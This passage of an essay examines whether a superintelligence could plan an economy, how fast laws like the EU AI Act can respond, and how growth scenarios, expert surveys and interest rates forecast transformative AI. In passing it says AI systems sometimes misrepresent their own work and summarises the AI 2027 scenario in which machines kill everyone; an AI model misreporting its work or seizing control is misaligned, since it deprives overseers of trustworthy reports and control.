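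Planners could also split the economy into parts and plan each one separately. Shalizi points out that each part would then be much like a firm, and mismatches between the parts would be like those in a market. The planners would have to connect the parts through something like trade, which is close to what Lange conceded.

Fixed costs also make planning harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred, so inputs don't rise in proportion to output. When many activities are like this, no general method finds the best plan quickly. Markets don't find it either, and fixed costs often lead to monopolies. A plan should therefore be compared with what markets actually achieve, and a superintelligence might do better than the market even with an imperfect plan.

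AI would also make the economy harder to plan. A superintelligence could plan the economy of 1983 much more easily than an economy full of other superintelligences. If AI-run firms doubled the number of products every year, a planner using this method would need 11 times as much computing power as the year before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, call this a "red queen" problem, in which the machines that help with planning also create more situations to plan for.

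### Knowledge that nobody has written down

More computing power doesn't help if the planner lacks the facts. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, distinguishes economic data, such as incomes and credit scores, from economic knowledge. Such knowledge belongs to particular people in particular situations, and much of it is tacit, meaning they can't easily put it into words. Acemoglu (2023), in an essay the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with this knowledge.

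The AI company Thinking Machines has used this argument, citing Hayek against relying on one centralised intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek. The company sells tools for customising AI models, so it also has a commercial reason to hold this view.

Some tacit knowledge has turned out to be easier to collect than Hayek expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems learn to recognise faces and drive cars from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Walmart's headquarters can learn from sales records what a local shopkeeper once knew about his customers. But machines still learn poorly from rare cases, and they can't learn from events that no sensor records. This part of Hayek's argument gets weaker as recording spreads and machines need fewer examples to learn.

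People may also lie to the planner. A Soviet manager who missed a target could lose his career. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, notes that someone judged by quantity would rather make ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones, but treats poor allocation as the main problem. Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for deliberate lies.

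A superintelligence could check a factory's report against its electricity use and deliveries, or put the factory under an AI system with no career to protect. That would remove some reasons to lie, but not all. AI systems sometimes misrepresent their own work, and households would still exaggerate their need for a larger flat if the plan gave more to those who claimed to need more.

Planners can check factories more easily than they can check what people want. Every plan needs weights that set how many towels one more nappy is worth. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials have to fill in millions of details, and Shalizi argues that these are also choices about values. A dictator can't form real preferences about everything either. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* distinguishes knowledge from information and stresses that market outcomes come from people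 choosing and acting. Someone may not know whether she prefers a bigger kitchen or a shorter commute until she has to pay for one.

A planner could keep the shops and let people spend their incomes as they liked, as Lange proposed. It could then use their purchases to calculate a "shadow price" for each machine and material, the amount one more unit would add to the value of everything produced. Cosmos Institute claims that even a superintelligence needs prices, and Hayek agreed that a single mind with all the facts would have to use such numbers. But neither claim proves that the numbers must come from private trade.

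Mises's objection is therefore weaker against a planner that keeps consumer markets. Such a planner would still have trouble with new products, because nobody has bought them yet. In a market, thousands of people can back different ideas with their own money. A single planner could also run thousands of experiments, but it would choose and judge them all by the same standards.

### Planning inside firms

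Planning is already normal inside companies. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars seeing the Earth as mostly large organisations, with markets as thin lines between them. Shalizi adds that companies can plan because profit, measured in market prices, gives them a clear goal. A planner for the whole economy would have no such goal to start from.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI would move more decisions into such organisations. They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. The model formalises Hayek's argument as the case in which only the managers can hold the local knowledge. In that case they should own the cafés, because ownership rewards them for learning what their customers like.

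AI could change the result by making that knowledge easy to transfer and by letting headquarters process more of it. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. $N$ is the number of cafés, and $K$ is the number whose information headquarters can handle. $\alpha$ is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could achieve alone.

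Suppose there are 100 cafés and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If headquarters can handle information from only 10 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition. If it can handle all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 but a third in 2007. These examples show that computers can move decisions from shops to headquarters, but they are weak evidence that anyone could replace markets, because the chains still bought their flour, buildings and labour at market prices.

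In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI could also decentralize decisions. A franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI gave a restaurant owner the same forecasting and stock control as a large chain, she might no longer need to belong to one. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

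Which effect is larger depends mostly on who can use the best systems. Goldfarb expects AI to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did. But if a few companies kept their best systems to themselves, power could become concentrated, as Chan and colleagues fear, even though goods still had prices and there was no central plan.

### How long a law takes

Governments that leave production to markets still have to decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, which experiments are too dangerous and how to tax machines. The European Union's AI Act is one of the most ambitious attempts so far. The last column of the table shows how much technological progress would happen in the same time if research ran ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

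| Step | Date | Years since the proposal | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 | – |
| Parliament and member states agree on its content | December 2023 | 2.6 | 26 years |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | 33 years |
| Bans on some uses of AI begin to apply | February 2025 | 3.8 | 38 years |
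| Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 4.3 | 43 years |
| First duties for high-risk systems are due to apply | December 2027 | 6.6 | 66 years |
| Remaining duties for high-risk systems are due to apply | August 2028 | 7.3 | 73 years |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them this summer, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

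The technology changed while legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add such rules. If the technology developed ten times faster, an equally large surprise might arrive every couple of months.

Governments can legislate faster than the AI Act suggests. Part of the Act's delay is deliberate, because companies need time to comply. A law can also cover machines that don't exist yet if it forbids a harm instead of a particular technology. In an emergency, Britain's Parliament can pass a law within days. The Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after its introduction, partly because officials had earlier drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

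AI could help draft laws and find their loopholes, but people would still have to read the laws, bargain over them and vote. If AI had halved the time from the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act to the Act's entry into force, the process would still have taken more than a year and a half.

### Preparing before the evidence is complete

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments take the same approach as with the influenza bill, preparing measures now and activating them as evidence emerges, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, about when the last of the AI Act's duties are due to apply.

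Their first priority is information. Companies would report how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power stations.

Governments could also prepare ways to slow AI development, such as limiting how much more capable a company's systems may become within a given period, or arranging with data centres how to pause particular research. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. To help society adapt, they suggest emergency plans for mass job losses, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that help courts and legislatures check the executive.

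Policies that take effect only after certain evidence appears need a trigger that officials can measure. Suppose a law took effect once AI progress reached 2.5 times its earlier pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so regulators could not have told whether the company had reached that threshold. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin with reporting.

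Governments can't prepare for everything at once, and some problems may become much easier with a superintelligence's help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't just make AI systems safe and leave everything else to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a problem will arrive before trustworthy AI help does, and whether solving it requires starting early.

An AI-designed disease could fail the first test if it appeared before reliable AI advisers did. Agreements to share power fail the second, because once one side has won, it has little reason to sign one. Slow institutions are another example, since a government can't make good use of AI advice if its rules prevent officials from using the tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend removing such obstacles now and spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries.

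By the same tests, detailed rules for mining a particular asteroid could probably wait, but governments might need to decide sooner who may claim asteroids at all. The tests are harder to apply when nobody knows in what order the technologies will arrive. Waiting also assumes that people will recognise good AI advice and that those in power will follow it.

### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

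Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, see much less need for special measures. If adoption took about forty years, as it did for electric motors in factories, a government could pass five laws in succession, even if each took as long as the AI Act. It could watch how hospitals and employers used AI, correct its own mistakes and avoid writing rules for dangers that never appeared. Rules written too early can also do lasting damage, for example by protecting companies that already dominate the market.

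Chan and colleagues accept several reasons why there might be more time. AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything, and AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Lawmakers also sometimes have time to react, as when they added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before it was finished.

But slow adoption by hospitals and employers would not delay new weapons or AI companies' own research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

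Even people who expect slow change have a reason to support reporting requirements. The requirements would cost far less than a pause in research, and if progress stayed gradual, the reports would provide evidence against stricter rules.

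## Scenarios, expert surveys and market prices as forecasts

Any estimate of how long governments have to prepare depends on forecasts, which range from slightly faster growth by 2030 to superintelligence in 2028. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives widely different futures from a single model, which shows how much the results depend on the inputs.

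### How assumptions become growth figures

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper's main inputs are how much work AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them.

A rough calculation multiplies these inputs together, much as Acemoglu's estimate did. Suppose cognitive work makes up 40% of all costs, AI can do 50% of that work, firms use AI for 50% of what it can do, and AI cuts the cost of the work it does by 50%. Output then rises by about 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If the last three inputs were each 80% instead, the gain would be about 20%. People who disagree moderately about each input can therefore make very different forecasts.

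In the full model's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 45%. If GDP without AI is set at 100, workers as a group earn 59.4 (45% of 132) instead of 60, so the owners of capital get the whole gain.

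Growth of 15% is only half the threshold for explosive growth, but this scenario is not an upper limit. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Two other models, one by Korinek, Davidson and colleagues and one by Jones and Tonetti, can produce one.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and people can make as many copies as they need. Across many simulations with different inputs, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation.

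Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy is three to four times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A steady lead of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth would make it only about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of simulations with extremely fast growth must raise the average greatly. Agent World also grows faster almost by definition, because slow population growth limits research only in Tool World. More usefully, Sytsma finds that the lead depends mostly on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run and on how much people invest in computing.

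In GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI released in 2025, a single planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary machines, AI chips and research. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. With the default inputs, growth reaches double digits well before AI can do every task. But the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in the first year, which is roughly a fifth of world output and tens of times what companies were spending. Either investors were missing a very large opportunity, or the model overstates how quickly and surely the investment would pay off.

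US Federal Reserve staff have begun their own modelling, and Warsh (2026) introduced their scenarios at a conference on 16 November in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*. IANS's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers* quotes him calling them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Warsh refers to AI as "super intelligence", but AP explains that an executive order requires federal agencies to use this term, so the scenarios are not necessarily about systems more capable than today's.

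| Scenario | Main assumption | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI's effects match low published estimates | 2030 | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Effects match forecasts by banks and consultants in 2023 | 2030 | GDP 8.3% higher |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 2030 | GDP 32% higher |
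| Sytsma | AI systems can replace people instead of only assisting them | 2045 | Growth 2.6 points a year faster (median) |
| GATE | With enough computing, AI can do every task | Until full automation | Double-digit growth before full automation |
| Federal Reserve, shared gains | Workers and owners both benefit | Not given | Growth above its long-run average, close to full employment |
| Federal Reserve, disruption | AI displaces many workers | Not given | Growth above average, higher unemployment |
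| Federal Reserve, disappointment | Returns on AI investment fall short | Not given | A slowdown and no gain in productivity |

Press accounts of Warsh's speech give no growth rates or probabilities, so nobody can test the staff's scenarios against later data. The scenarios include a possibility that the other models leave out, in which companies invest heavily, share prices fall and unemployment rises. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits financial disruption, though it could matter in any of their scenarios.

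### Forecasts told as stories

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the future month by month. A fictional American company automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and the machines kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. Some of its authors already expected later dates when they published it.

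In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the events the story places in December 2027 would happen around mid-2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months.

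Readers can check a scenario sooner than a growth model because it makes many small predictions that come due long before the main one. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI assistance would make algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. METR later estimated about twice the earlier pace for Anthropic, which is in the same range, though METR measured something slightly different. But accurate early predictions don't confirm the later ones, which depend on feedback that is not yet strong.

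Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, told investors in a letter dated 24 November 2026 that full superintelligence would arrive in 2028. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese news report on his letter. He admits that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data. Anthropic's own index put the share of research that Claude leads at 26% in August 2026. Reaching half by June would require growth at a similar pace to that since February, or slower, but going from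 half to 95% in five months would require much faster growth.

He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That would be about 3% of global white-collar pay, or $20 million from each of 50,000 firms. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October, and most professional investors expect it to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027.

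Aschenbrenner would gain a great deal if investors believed him. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The article also credits his 2024 essay with more or less predicting the current boom in AI investment. That record is a reason to take his spending forecasts seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether the spending will produce a superintelligence.

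### What experts expect

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

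| Who answered | What they forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
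| Users of the website Metaculus, April 2026 | First "general AI system" | 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people who have predicted past events unusually well. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. The years in the table assume that this happens, and would be later if they allowed for the 20% chance that it doesn't.

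Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet. A system has to pass a long conversation test, do well on written questions and assemble a model car, but it doesn't have to outperform professionals in every office job. The 18-year gap between its users' forecasts and the experts' therefore overstates their disagreement.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.3% chance and the median AI expert 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of general AI moved from 2062 to 2032 in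 less than six years.

We can't judge from this record whose growth forecasts to trust. The AI experts' forecasts about the Olympiad were closer than the superforecasters', but the Olympiad tested mathematics, and nobody has yet been able to grade a forecast of how a superintelligence affects GDP. Some predictions of when superintelligence would arrive, including Good's, have been too early.

### Where economists and AI researchers differ

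O'Neill and colleagues turned five published accounts into paths for world income per person up to 2050, ranging from human extinction to an intelligence explosion. They say the paths differ so widely mainly because AI researchers usually expect artificial general intelligence, while most economists do not. Many low estimates consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4.

That explains the older estimates better than the newer ones. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in rich countries within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline and expect long and unpredictable delays before the effects reach GDP.

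The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). It asked economists to suppose that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even under that assumption, the typical economist forecast growth below 5% a year, along with a large fall in the share of adults who work or look for work.

People at AI companies often expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Amodei's suggestion of 10% to 15% a year, and advice from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. After 15 years, an economy growing 4.5% a year would be almost twice its original size, while one growing 12.5% a year would be almost six times as large as when it started.

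Where people work doesn't fully explain these views. Imas works at Google DeepMind, and Korinek and colleagues wrote for an institute at Amodei's company, yet growth in their model reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. The public is not especially sceptical. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, the median answers implied that GDP would be about 8% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

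### What interest rates can reveal

A person who expects to be much richer soon has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If many people expected explosive growth, lenders would demand a high return. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, first published in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to test what investors believe. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so a belief that AI will cause extinction should raise interest rates too.

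The standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is roughly

$$r=\rho+\gamma g+\delta$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If $\rho$ is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

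Long-term interest rates matter most because they cover the years in which growth might explode. Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next few decades.

The thirty-year real rate on American government bonds was about 2.5% for much of 2025, well below the roughly 4% it reached in early 2000. The Federal Reserve's main rate is of little use for this test because it is a short-term rate and is not adjusted for inflation. It has been between 3.75% and 4% since September 2026, and Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reports that investors expect another rise in December.

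Low long-term rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion, but they may still think one is fairly likely. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% after the first ten. With the same values for impatience and $\gamma$, the formula implies these rates on a thirty-year bond:

| Chance that growth jumps | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
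| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A one-in-five chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate on bonds by less than a percentage point. The effect is small because people buy bonds mainly to have money in futures where they will need it, and after twenty years of explosive growth they would hardly need it. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide an effect of this size.

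The test could also fail if most people did not expect to share in the growth. Workers who expected to lose their wages soon would save more, which would push interest rates down. Wealthy investors might also save more if they believed whoever owned capital when the rapid growth began would stay rich and powerful.

Higher rates could be misleading too. According to AP, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson says permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates by making firms want to invest more. But firms are already borrowing to build data centres, which could raise rates even if the AI systems inside them disappoint. The war with Iran has also raised costs, making investors expect higher rates, according to Mint.

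Investors who see an explosion coming might also be unable to move prices. They could bet against long-term bonds, but they would have to survive any losses until other investors agreed with them. Aschenbrenner's fund, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI, shows how difficult this is. When chip shares fell in July, it lost 67% in a month and had to sell about $16 billion of shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. Even if all his predictions come true, the fund won't benefit from the shares it sold.

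Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Aschenbrenner predicts that more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 will become nearly worthless, so on his view the index could fall during the fastest economic growth in history.

### How independent the forecasts are

Several forecasts that seem to support one another have common origins. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with GATE and *AI 2027*, among others, so its resemblance to them is not independent confirmation. The Korinek model, GATE and Sytsma's model all build on the research equation that Jones introduced in 1995. If machines changed how research effort turns into new ideas, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

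Many of the people also overlap. Jones, who is at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford, also helps lead the Fed's task force on AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). The technology investor Marc Andreessen is another of the task force's leaders. Halperin worked on both the interest-rate test and Davidson and colleagues' growth model. The foundation Open Philanthropy has funded RAND, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, though RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

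The forecasts of AI progress also share data. *AI 2027* and Tadepalli's model both use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) shows that Aschenbrenner relies mainly on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which uses Anthropic's internal data.

Agreement among forecasts is much less informative when they share sources. If five equally good forecasts had unrelated errors, averaging them would cut the typical error by 55%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut it by only 8%. Nobody has measured the correlation. Bond prices are probably the most independent evidence, since they depend on the decisions of many investors who have never used these models. But those investors may not have thought much about superintelligence.
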